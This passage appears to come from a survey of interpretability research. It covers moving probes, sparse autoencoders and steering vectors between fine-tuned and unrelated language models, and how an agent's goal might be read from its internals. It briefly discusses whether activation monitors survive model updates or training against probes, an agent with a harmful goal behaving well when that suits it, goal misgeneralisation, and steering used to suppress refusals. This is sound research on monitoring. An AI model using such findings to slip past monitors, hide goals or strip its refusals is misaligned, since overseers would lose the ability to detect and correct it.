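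Those false alarms also suggest that the probes partly detect alarming wording instead of harm. On XSTest, a classifier given only the prompt text had an AUC of 0.73, well below the probes. But on OR-Bench its AUC was 0.64, and the probe for Llama-3.1-8B was only slightly better at 0.67. To the extent that a probe detects wording, its transfer is unsurprising, because the base model and its successor receive the same words.

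Tsatsos could not test models trained only by reinforcement learning, because the available checkpoints had barely changed. For each prompt, their activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, compared with 0.79–0.96 for the distilled models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a way to study larger changes by running every checkpoint through one fixed SAE and recording how each latent's average activation shifts and whether it rises and falls with the reward.

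*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that other probes became less accurate after fine-tuning with *adapters*, small sets of extra weights added to a model during training. New probes fitted to the updated activations recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information was still there but had moved away from the old probes' directions. The loss depended on the purpose of the fine-tuning. Privacy training most affected the accuracy of probes for private information, but safety training left a probe for refusal comparatively stable.

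### When fine-tuning targets the property itself

Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found a similar contrast between truth and refusal. The direction for truthfulness was highly similar in base and fine-tuned models, and researchers could use one model's direction to intervene on the other. The refusal direction differed between the models and transferred poorly. A base model needs to track what is true to predict text, but predicting text rarely requires refusing anything, so refusal depends more on later training.

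The training method makes a difference as well. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models to refuse harmful requests in three ways:

- *Imitation:* the model learns to reproduce example answers.
- *Reasoning:* the examples also explain why each request is safe or harmful.
- *Preference:* the model learns to favour the better of two answers.

In all three models, each fine-tuning method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other methods. The directions from imitation and preference training were more similar to each other than to the one from reasoning training.

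The angles alone don't show that refusal works differently. In the late layers of Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between the imitation and preference directions fell from 0.80 to 0.72, so the angle between them grew from 37° to 44°. These angles are not much larger than the rotations in the models Tsatsos studied, where the probes kept working.

Interventions give better evidence. Nguyen and colleagues ran a model on a harmful prompt, replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on a harmless prompt, and measured how the model's tendency to refuse changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the component with the largest effect after imitation training was an attention head, which moves information between tokens. After reasoning training, it was a last-layer block that processes each token separately. After preference training, the effect was spread over several such blocks.

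The effects of steering also differed between models. Adding the refusal direction to Gemma's activations at a fixed strength cut the success rate of adversarial prompts from 36% to 17% in the reasoning-trained model, but only from 43% to 35% in the imitation-trained one. Steering impaired Llama much more. At half that strength, all three Llama versions answered at most 4% of questions on a knowledge test correctly, compared with about 30% without steering.

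The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the training method. Preference training used a different number of prompts because it needs pairs of answers. Nguyen and colleagues also used a single seed, so we don't know how much two runs of the same method would differ.

### Crosscoders

An old dictionary cannot show features that fine-tuning has added. To find these, researchers use a *crosscoder*, a type of SAE that learns one dictionary for two models. Each latent j has a single activation fⱼ for a given input but two directions, bⱼ for the base model and cⱼ for the chat model:

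base activations ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

chat activations ≈ f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + …

If bⱼ is near zero and cⱼ is not, the latent seems to exist only in the chat model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that many such latents are artefacts of the crosscoder's penalty on active latents, fⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖).

In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty removes a direction that the base model has. Suppose a latent's activation is 1, its true strength is 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, and the penalty's weight is 0.4. Training then minimises (0.15 − b)² + 0.4b over the length b ≥ 0 for the base model, which gives b = 0. The same calculation for the chat model gives 0.8. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has a weak version of it.

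In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder splits one shared feature into a separate latent for each model. If both directions have length 1, a shared latent adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, and two separate latents also add 2, so the penalty does not favor the shared one.

Minder and colleagues compared this crosscoder with one that keeps a fixed number of the most active latents in each batch and doesn't penalise length. In the second design, splitting a feature in two uses two of that fixed number instead of one. On Gemma 2 2B, the first crosscoder found 3,176 latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most failed a check on whether the base model lacked them. Most of the chat-only latents from the second crosscoder passed. They included latents that respond to false statements by the user, to questions about the model's own feelings and to particular reasons for refusing.

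To test whether these latents mattered, the researchers added some of them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. They ranked the second crosscoder's latents by how specific each seemed to the chat model. Of the 3,176 highest-ranked latents, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's normal output over the opening words of a reply, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. Even the full dictionary closed only 59% of the gap over whole replies, so it misses much of what fine-tuning changed.

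A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different inputs. Each latent has the same activation in both models, so a feature that becomes active on different inputs after fine-tuning may appear as a separate chat-only latent. The chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues found are therefore compatible with Galichin and colleagues' view that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing features. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* used crosscoders to study training for reasoning and likewise found that this training repurposed features common to both models, while suppressing some that only the base model had.

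### A checklist for reuse

1. *Find out what the later training was for.* If it targeted the property that the tool reads, such as refusal or privacy, expect to need a new tool. If developers trained the model against the probe itself, fit a new probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that the harmful signal could still be read linearly when researchers kept refitting the probe during such training.
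2. *Compare activations on the same inputs.* If they are almost identical, reuse is probably safe, but the test says nothing about larger changes. A large rotation is a reason to test the tool, not to discard it.
3. *Test a probe on labelled examples from the successor.* Use the kind of text and the chat format that the model will meet in practice. Compare the old probe with a new one and with a classifier that sees only the text.
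4. *Set the threshold again.* Include benign prompts that sound harmful, and measure how many the probe flags.
5. *Check an SAE on both added loss and unexplained variance.* Look separately at line breaks and special tokens. If the fit is poor, try training the old SAE a little further before building a new one.
6. *Relabel the latents that matter.* Look at which inputs activate them in the successor, since a description written for the base model may no longer apply.
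7. *Test steering vectors for side effects.* Measure the intended change in behaviour and the model's general ability at several strengths.

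## Moving interpretability tools between unrelated models

A fine-tuned model keeps its base model's coordinates, but separately trained models don't share coordinates. Their layers may differ in width, and even if the widths match, a direction that encodes refusal in one model may encode nothing in particular in the other. To move a tool between them, researchers have to work out which features correspond or learn a map between the two sets of activations. Both approaches work only if the models have features in common.

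### Neurons and latents that recur

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for common features under favourable conditions, comparing five GPT-2 models with the same design and training data but different random seeds. They matched each neuron with the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over 100 million tokens of text.

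The best of thousands of correlations will be fairly high even without a real match. The researchers therefore repeated the search with random mixtures of each layer's neurons and calculated

excess correlation = average best correlation with a neuron − average best correlation with a random mixture.

They called a neuron *universal* if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (just over 1%) met this threshold, compared with about 4% in GPT-2 small. Most universal neurons had a clear meaning. For example, one responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another to medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that over 80% of universal neurons stay universal at later training checkpoints and that removing them significantly increases the loss.

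These low percentages may understate how often features recur, because two models could encode the same feature along a direction that involves many neurons, and a comparison of single neurons would miss it. SAEs can find such directions, so later studies compared SAE latents instead.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired each latent in one model's SAE with the latent in another model's SAE that was most correlated with it on the same tokens. They then tested whether the paired latents' directions were arranged similarly in the two models. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, a score based on canonical correlations was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs, so a linear map could bring the two sets of directions into fairly close agreement. The distances between directions agreed only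 weakly, with a representational similarity analysis (RSA) score of 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs.

These scores describe only the pairs of latents that remained after filtering, typically about 20%. Lan and colleagues first removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose top tokens had no keyword in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. The method also requires both models to use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

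### SAEs have their own training objective

The latents without a match might represent features that only one model has, or they might be artifacts of the SAEs. To separate these explanations, we need to know how much two SAEs trained on the same model differ.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on one model with the same data in the same order, changing only the initial weights. An SAE has an encoder, which detects each latent, and a decoder, which holds the latent's direction. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched those of the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

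SAEs with about 33,000 latents trained on Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their latents, and SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, an average of about 35% of each SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. Many of these latents had clear meanings, so a single SAE probably misses some interpretable features.

An invented example shows how two equally good SAEs can disagree. Suppose that a model places four breeds of dog at the corners of a square, with size on one axis and coat on the other:

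- small and smooth: (−1, −1)
- small and rough: (−1, 1)
- large and smooth: (1, −1)
- large and rough: (1, 1)

An SAE has two latents for representing dogs and can activate only one at a time. It could learn "small" and "large", with directions (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which leaves a squared error of 1 for each breed. It could also learn "smooth" and "rough", with the same error. No other pair of latents does better, so which pair it learns depends on the initial weights.

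Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from different seeds overlapped less as their dictionaries grew, even though a larger dictionary has room for more features. Longer training increased the overlap. SAEs trained with the penalty ‖z‖₁ were also more consistent across seeds than *TopK* SAEs, which keep only the k most active latents for each input.

The SAE's objective can also produce a match. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the activations, an SAE cannot reliably separate them by reconstruction alone. Suppose two language models represent "yellow" and "sour" along perpendicular directions, but the SAEs' training text mentions them only when it describes lemons. Two latents, each with a strength of 1, would incur a total penalty of 2, while a single latent pointing halfway between them would incur a penalty of only √2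 ≈ 1.41. Both SAEs would learn a "yellow and sour" latent, and the two would match perfectly, although neither model has such a feature.

Comparing latents across models fairly requires knowing how well latents match between two SAEs trained on the same model. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) measured both in *SharedSAE* by pairing each latent with its best match. The median correlation was 0.77 for two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds, and 0.45 for SAEs trained on different models. Matching raw activations across models gave 0.14. The cross-model SAE result was therefore about halfway between the raw-activation floor and the same-model ceiling, although the ceiling comes from a single pair of SAEs.

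### One dictionary for several models

Ognev and colleagues avoid differences between seeds by training one dictionary on several models at once. Their method, SharedSAE, has six steps:

1. *Match the text.* One tokenizer may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". SharedSAE extends whichever piece of text is shortest until the pieces from all the models read the same. It then takes each model's activations at the last token of its piece.
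2. *Encode.* Each model has its own encoder, which converts its activations into strengths for the same 32,768 latents.
3. *Choose the latents.* SharedSAE rescales each model's list of strengths to length 1, adds the lists together, and keeps the 128 latents with the highest totals. All the models use these latents.
4. *Decode.* Each model has its own decoder, which reconstructs the model's activations from its strengths for the 128 latents. A latent therefore has a separate direction in each model.
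5. *Decode across models.* Each model's strengths, after rescaling, also go into every other model's decoder, which has to reconstruct the other model's activations.
6. *Train for use with one model.* In half of the training steps, the strengths from one randomly chosen model determine the 128 latents for all of them.

Training minimises

average error on a model's own activations + average error across models + a small term that revives unused latents.

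The last step lets researchers use the dictionary on one model without running the others. A crosscoder, by contrast, computes a single activation for each latent from all of its models together.

The rescaling in step 3 matters because typical activation sizes in the models differed by a factor of about a thousand. Suppose model A gives three latents strengths of (6, 8, 0) and model B gives them (0, 300, 400). Adding these would give the third latent the highest total, even though A does not activate it. Rescaling gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the second latent then has the highest total, 1.4. In the real models, Gemma accounted for 93% of the total without rescaling.

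Ognev and colleagues trained the dictionary on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, using 3.9 million matched positions in English web text. They then used it on each model alone and compared it with a dedicated SAE for that model.

| Measure (average of four models) | SharedSAE | Dedicated SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.803 | 0.831 |
| Share of loss recovered, relative to replacing the layer with its average | 0.957 | 0.963 |
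| Change in next-token predictions (KL divergence; lower is better) | 0.330 | 0.274 |

SharedSAE kept 96.6% of the dedicated SAEs' explained variance, though it disturbed the models' predictions somewhat more. When 128 latents were selected for a token separately from each model's strengths, an average of 59 were common to all four models, compared with about 3 by chance. A given latent's strengths in two models had a median correlation of 0.79, about 1.8 times the figure for the best matches between separate SAEs.

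The main practical benefit would be that latents need labelling only once. The researchers took a stratified sample of 90 latents from a set chosen for consistent use across models, and labelled each latent once per model, using its top examples in that model. For 88 of them, all four labels named the same concept. In an automatic test on 100 latents sampled by how often they were active, only 17% had a common label that was clear in at least one model, though these labels were usually clear in the other models too. Dedicated SAEs also produced few clear labels, so the low coverage isn't specific to sharing latents across models.

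### Adding a model to a frozen dictionary

To add a new model, Ognev and colleagues keep the dictionary and its labels fixed and train only the new model's encoder and decoder. They use the latents selected with the original models as a reference, but in half of the training steps they instead select latents by their strengths in the new model.

They tested this by leaving out each of the four models in turn, training a dictionary on the other three, and then adding the fourth. The added models averaged 98% of a dedicated SAE's explained variance. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Hunyuan-1.8B, both added to the four-model dictionary, reached 101%. Qwen3.5-2B, which differs in design and mostly uses a form of attention that needs less computation, reached 97%. When the training for Qwen3.5 left out the steps in which its own strengths determined the latents, it reached only 43%, because the encoder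 had learned to work with latents selected by the other models and could not select suitable ones itself.

All of these models have about 2 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the tests used English text and late layers. It is unclear how well the method would work on much larger models.

### How much of the sharing the loss produces

SharedSAE's loss rewards agreement between models, so we can't treat all of that agreement as a finding about the models. Using the same active latents for both models also inflates the correlations. Suppose a latent is active on 1% of tokens, always in both models at once. When active, its strength in each model averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two strengths are unrelated. Their correlation over all tokens is still 0.80, because both are zero on the other 99%.

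To measure the effect of training across models, Ognev and colleagues removed step 5 in an earlier version of the experiment. The reconstruction of each model's own activations hardly changed, but the median correlation between models fell from 0.87 to 0.70. Of the 50 tokens that most activated a latent in each model, the number shared by all four models fell from 20 to 10. The loss therefore produced a substantial part of the agreement. The remaining agreement was partly due to the common choice of latents, which was still in place.

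Two other results do not depend on which latents the dictionary contains. First, a linear map fitted directly between two models' activations explained an average of 61% of the variance in the second model, so the models shared much of their information before anyone trained a dictionary. Second, the arrangement of the latents' directions in different models had an RSA of 0.31, compared with 0 for shuffled latents. This is weaker evidence of similarity than the correlations.

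Attaching a model to a frozen dictionary is a stricter test, because the new model cannot influence what the latents mean. But training still pushes the new model's encoder towards the latents that the other models use. Each latent's encoder is essentially a linear probe, so successful attachment shows that the latent can be decoded from the new model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Attaching a network with random weights would help show how much of the success depends on what the models learned, especially since Usama and Chang found that untrained language models can resemble one another closely.

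Interventions test more directly how models use a latent, and they showed only partial agreement between models. Adding a latent's direction to two models' activations made some of the same words more likely, but the models shared only about 19% of the top 30. At a strength that visibly reduced fluency, a latent for geology steered all four models towards its topic, while latents for religion, war reporting and nutrition each steered three. Latents that detected particular words, such as the names of months, did not steer any model at any strength.

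The method is also poorly suited to finding features unique to one model. Only 24 latents, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in one model and essentially not in the others. We should expect few, because a latent that only one model can use doesn't help reconstruct the others. Features like the model-specific dimensions that Mahner and colleagues found in vision models might be missing from the dictionary.

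### Moving a tool through a linear map

Researchers can also keep an existing tool and learn a map between two models. Suppose that we built a probe with weights w on model A and want to use it on model B. We run the same text through both models and fit a matrix M and a vector b so that

h_A ≈ M h_B + b.

The probe's score on A is then approximately

w·h_A ≈ (Mᵀw)·h_B + w·b,

so Mᵀw works as a probe on B. A steering vector v requires a map in the other direction, h_B ≈ N h_A + c. Adding v to A's activations corresponds to adding Nv to B's, and the constant c cancels out.

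In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained such maps in both directions between smaller and larger models of the same family. They also trained the two maps to undo each other. Probes moved from Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model.

Steering was less reliable. Chen and colleagues took vectors that make a model reply in a chosen language and moved them between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Some worked nearly as well as vectors built on the receiving model, while others barely worked. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better. Vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results. Steering may be less reliable partly because a steering vector's effect, unlike a probe's output, depends on how the receiving model's later layers respond.

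Chen and colleagues moved a whole SAE by mapping the larger model's activations into the smaller model, applying the SAE there, and mapping the result back. For Gemma 2, unexplained variance rose from 0.21 to 0.42. One reason is that the smaller model's layer has only 2,304 dimensions to the larger one's 3,584, so the moved SAE cannot represent anything in the remaining 1,280. But with the Pythia models, further training from the moved SAE reached high explained variance with 30–50% less computation than training from scratch, including the computation used to learn the maps.

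Latents that track sentence structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Latents for particular topics tended to transfer either very well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mainly for more specific topics.

Moving tools between model families is harder because the models also differ in training data and tokenizer. Oozeer and colleagues (2025), cited in Kim, Mun and Han's *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), moved safety interventions through learned maps but found some models difficult to match. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) describes maps that relate many layers of one model to many layers of another. To suppress refusals in a model without its own steering vector, the method maps the model's activations into a second model, applies the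 second model's vector, and maps the resulting change back. This method outperformed all those it was compared with.

### A common space for many models

Maps between pairs of models become unwieldy as the number of models grows, because ten models would need 90 maps to cover every pair in both directions. Kim and colleagues instead connect each model to a common space with two linear adapters, one into the space and one out of it. They train the adapters to preserve each model's activations and to place the same text at the same point, whichever model processes it. A small network shared by all the models helps organise the space. Adding another model then requires training only its two adapters, on unlabelled text.

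Kim and colleagues built the space from four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and then added OLMo-2-7B. They trained probes for nine properties, including refusal, toxicity and sentiment, using only activations from the four original models. The probes had an average AUC of 0.966 on those models and 0.959 on OLMo. Probes trained separately on each original model averaged 0.963. For a property related to social bias, however, the AUC was only 0.853 on OLMo, compared with at least 0.956 on every original model.

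Other tools lost more performance. An SAE trained in the common space increased OLMo's loss by 0.40, compared with 0.13 for OLMo's own SAE. Kim and colleagues report that it retained 94% of the dedicated SAE's benefit, but their baseline is setting the whole layer to zero. They also used an interpreter built for Qwen2.5-7B to describe OLMo's activations in words. A classifier correctly identified which of the nine properties a text had been chosen to test from 95% of the descriptions for Qwen and 85% of those for OLMo. Nearly all of the difference came from the sentiment texts, where accuracy for OLMo was only 6%. The sentiment probe worked well on OLMo, so the information had reached the common space and was lost later.

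These results apply to models that had passed a compatibility test. Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map between each candidate model's activations and those of Llama-3.2-3B, then checked how often the correct activation, out of 4,096, was the closest to the predicted one. Four of the nine candidates scored at least 98.6%, and the other five, including Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-4B, scored below 5%.

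That does not prove that the rejected models have different features. A smaller Gemma 3 model was one of the four models in SharedSAE, where it worked well. One possible explanation is that a few extreme activations spoil the linear fit in some models. Ognev and colleagues report that the layers they used had no such activations. As with SAEs, an apparent mismatch could come from the comparison method.

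Kim and colleagues also tested whether one model could continue from another's activations. They ran a text through the first half of model A, converted its activation at the last token, and inserted it into model B. The combined model predicted the same next token as B alone in 72–88% of cases, more often than A and B normally agreed. With Llama as A and Qwen as B, the combined model identified itself as Qwen. B's later layers could use the converted activation, but they still largely determined the behaviour. B kept its own activations for the earlier tokens, which probably made it easier to continue from A's activation.

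### Translation without matched text

All of these methods need activations from several models on the same text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) removes that requirement for text-embedding models. Its method, vec2vec, learns to translate one model's vectors into another's without needing pairs of vectors from the same text. This is possible in principle if the two sets of vectors have similar and sufficiently irregular shapes. The sets can then be aligned by rotating one until its shape matches the other's, much as two copies of an unlabelled map can be lined up by their coastlines.

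When vectors from one embedding model were translated into two others, the correct vector was the closest match 99% of the time for the first and 95% for the second. For the second model, the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with the correct ones. A baseline that used optimal transport, a standard way to match two sets of points, averaged 0.85 but found the correct text essentially 0% of the time. Vectors from one model can all point in broadly similar directions, so a high cosine similarity does not show that a translation has preserved what distinguishes one text from another.

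The vectors here are the models' final outputs, which are trained for comparing texts. Good translation between them does not show that the same method would work on the middle layers of chat models, where researchers usually place probes.

### Choosing a route

| Route | Data needed | What it can preserve | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match latents from separate SAEs | The same tokens in both models, and an SAE for each | Labels of the matched latents | Most latents have no partner |
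| Train a shared dictionary | Millions of matched positions | Latents, their labels and some of their effects | Poor reconstruction, weak steering, or missing model-specific features |
| Map between two models | Matched text for each pair | Probes, some steering vectors, and a starting point for an SAE | High unexplained variance, or steering that works only for some properties |
| Connect models to a common space | About 10,000 matched positions or more for each new model | Probes, and to a lesser extent dictionaries and interpreters | The wrong text is closest, or one property fails while the average stays high |
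| Translate without matched text | Separate text for each model | Which text an embedding represents | The correct text is not the closest match, even if cosine similarity is high |

Training a new probe is often the simplest option. Kim and colleagues trained new probes on each model with only 200 labelled texts per property, and these worked about as well as the common probes. Moving a probe is more useful when labels are scarce, or when the examples are too sensitive to share with everyone who runs the new model. Moving a dictionary can save more work, because it avoids relabelling thousands of latents.

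If two models belong to the same family, a map between them is a reasonable first attempt. For several models from different families, a common space takes less work to extend, while a shared dictionary is better for reusing labels. In either case, a good first test is to have the map pick out the correct text from several thousand, which needs no labels and quickly reveals a complete failure. A model that passes still needs a separate test for each property, using examples from that model, because the average across nine properties would have hidden the interpreter's failure on sentiment.

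## What a goal would look like inside an agent

If an interpretability tool transfers between two agents, both probably represent the same thing, but they may use that representation differently. For example, an agent trained to find an object and an agent trained to avoid it both need to represent its location. To read a goal from a network's internals, researchers therefore have to distinguish what the agent represents from what it pursues.

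### Two agents and a piece of cheese

Suppose that two agents stand at the same junction of the same maze, with cheese two squares to the right. The seeker earns a reward for reaching cheese, and the avoider earns one for staying away from it. In each agent, an activation c holds the number of squares to the cheese, positive if it lies to the right and negative if it lies to the left. The final step computes

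probability of moving right = 1 / (1 + e^(−wc)),

where the weight w is 1 in the seeker and −1 in the avoider. With these invented numbers, the agents compare as follows.

| | Seeker | Avoider |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the cheese, read by a probe | 2 squares to the right | 2 squares to the right |
| Chance of moving right | 88% | 12% |
| Chance of moving right with c set to 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of moving right with c set to −2 | 12% | 88% |

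A probe trained on one agent works perfectly on the other. Deleting the location makes both agents choose at random, which shows that they use the location but not what they use it for. Replacing the location shows how their uses differ. With c set to −2, the seeker heads left, away from the real cheese, while the avoider heads right and runs into it. The agents differ only in the sign of one weight, which a probe on c cannot detect.

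An agent's behaviour can be a misleading guide to its goal, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). An agent may lack the ability to reach its goal, and one with a harmful goal may behave well when that serves its purposes. They told GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, to reach a goal square in grids written out as text. When a grid also contained a useless key, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. These moves alone don't show whether the agent was pursuing the key or following a pattern from text in which keys open doors.

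Probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's activations, including the positions of the agent and the goal square. But the prompt marks the goal square, so a model could represent its position just by processing the prompt.

A network can also represent someone else's goals. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a six-layer transformer trained to predict the behaviour of agents that pursued a series of subgoals. The data did not label the subgoals, but linear probes could identify them, with accuracy rising from 30% to about 50% near the middle of the network. Language models learn from text by people with many different goals, so we should expect them to represent goals they do not pursue.

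### What could carry a goal

An agent's goal could take at least three forms:

- *A value estimate:* the network computes how good each situation is, and the agent moves towards better ones.
- *A target variable:* the network stores a destination and passes it to a planner, which works out a route.
- *Habits:* the network has learned rules such as "go up or right when the way is clear". The rules lead somewhere, but no part of the network specifies where.

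Each should respond differently to decoding and intervention.

| Form | What decoding should find | What an intervention should do |
|---|---|---|
| Value estimate | A quantity that is high near what the agent pursues and low near what it avoids | Raising the value of a situation makes the agent choose moves that lead to it |
| Target variable | The place the agent is heading for, even when the cheese is somewhere else | Writing in a new place produces a sensible route there from many starting points |
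| Habits | The current situation and the next move, but no separately stored destination | Edits change particular moves, but no single edit produces a sensible route to any chosen place |

Decoding is the weaker test. If an agent always turns right, the maze's layout determines its destination, so a powerful enough probe could predict the destination even though the network doesn't store it. Likewise, a probe can read the avoider's values from the seeker's activations, because those values are −c. A real network may also combine several of these forms.

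### World models that get their goal from outside

Some agents have an explicit target variable by design. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) study a system with three parts. An encoder turns an image of the environment into a vector, a predictor estimates how an action will change that vector, and a planner tries out sequences of actions in the predictor. The planner chooses the sequence with the lowest

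cost = ‖predicted final vector − vector of a goal image‖².

A user can redirect the system just by supplying a different goal image. The predictor's weights stay the same, so inspecting them would not reveal where the system was heading.

Li and colleagues asked whether such predictors converge when trained separately on top of different image encoders. They compared each predictor with a reference predictor in five simulated environments. For two transformer encoders that started out quite unlike the reference, the neighbour score rose during training in most environments. The score stayed low for ResNet, a convolutional network.

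They also stitched the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, with a small trained network mapping between them. The stitched predictors reached the goal in 72–90% of trials in one maze-like environment but only 0–64% in another. The two that scored near zero both had early layers from the model that was the weakest planner of the three in that environment.

The predictors therefore converged only partly, even though they had the same training objective and environments. Complete convergence would still not have been evidence about goals, because the goal comes from outside the predictor. The theorem of Richens and colleagues has a similar implication.

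### Redirecting a maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for goals in a network with no built-in target variable. The network, taken from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), has 3.5 million parameters and chooses its moves from a picture of a maze. It was trained to reach cheese that was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the maze's top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

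Mini and colleagues examined 5,239 runs in which the network had to choose between the two, and it reached the cheese in 71% of them. A simple classifier given three distances predicted with 82% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the number of steps to it. A planner's choices should depend mainly on the number of steps, so the behavior looks more like a habit triggered by seeing cheese nearby.

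About halfway through the network is a layer with 128 *channels*, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. By looking at them, the researchers found 11 that tracked the cheese. They replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. The network's preferred move at the point of choice changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

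Changing a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the network to a different part of the maze. To measure how well this worked for a given square, the researchers took the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ of the moves along the direct path and calculated

path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the average probability per step was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. Over ten steps, these correspond to chances of about 1.3% and 2.6% of following the path without a wrong move, although an agent that strays can turn back.

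Moving the actual cheese redirected the network more reliably than editing the channels did, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways the researchers did not find. Edits also worked less well for squares far from the usual path to the top right. A planner with a fully general target variable should not have this weakness.

In another experiment, Mini and colleagues computed a steering vector by subtracting the activations without cheese from those with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, and the network often behaved as if the cheese were not there. Adding the vector did not change how often the network went to the cheese.

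The paper calls the 11 channels goal representations, but the avoider in the earlier example could have the same channels. Editing them seems to work by making the network respond to cheese that isn't there, and an avoider would respond by moving away. This network's tendency to approach cheese must come from how later layers use the channels, which the study did not trace.

### Changing the plans of a Sokoban agent

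In Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned to play from rewards, without a built-in world model or planner. The network has three layers with internal memory, runs three rounds of computation before every move, and was trained on 250 million moves.

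The researchers tested for two properties of each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each property had five values, the four directions and "never". A linear probe read the square's 32 activations, so it had 5 × 32 = 160 weights, too few to compute a route by itself. These probes did far better than probes that read the puzzle directly.

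The decoded directions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network extended several routes at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and replaced those that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers had the agent wait for five moves, the extra 15 rounds of computation made the decoded plans more accurate.

To check that the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a longer one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and its vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. They ran 200 levels of each type and repeated the test with random vectors of similar size.

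| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | Same, random vectors | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The results for random vectors varied widely, but the contrast is clear in the third layer. The network also began to benefit from extra waiting time at about the same point in training that its plans became decodable. This is good evidence that the network plans.

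The interventions are weaker evidence about the agent's goal, because every successful one ended with the boxes on their targets. They changed the agent's route but not its aim. The aim may lie in the weights that make plans grow backwards from target squares. One could test this by trying to make the network grow plans from another kind of square.

### One reward, several possible goals

Someone who knew exactly how an agent was trained might still not know which goal it had learned. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game with obstacles and enemies. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and only collecting it earned a reward. When the researchers later moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but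 pursues the wrong goal.

In the training levels, "get the coin" and "run to the end" always earn the same reward, so the agent learns whichever is easier. Features for obstacles, enemies and the end of the level are useful for both goals. Therefore, even if the training objective shapes an agent's features, we may not be able to tell from them which goal the agent learned.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it, even though always running to the end would have missed at most about two coins in every 100 levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

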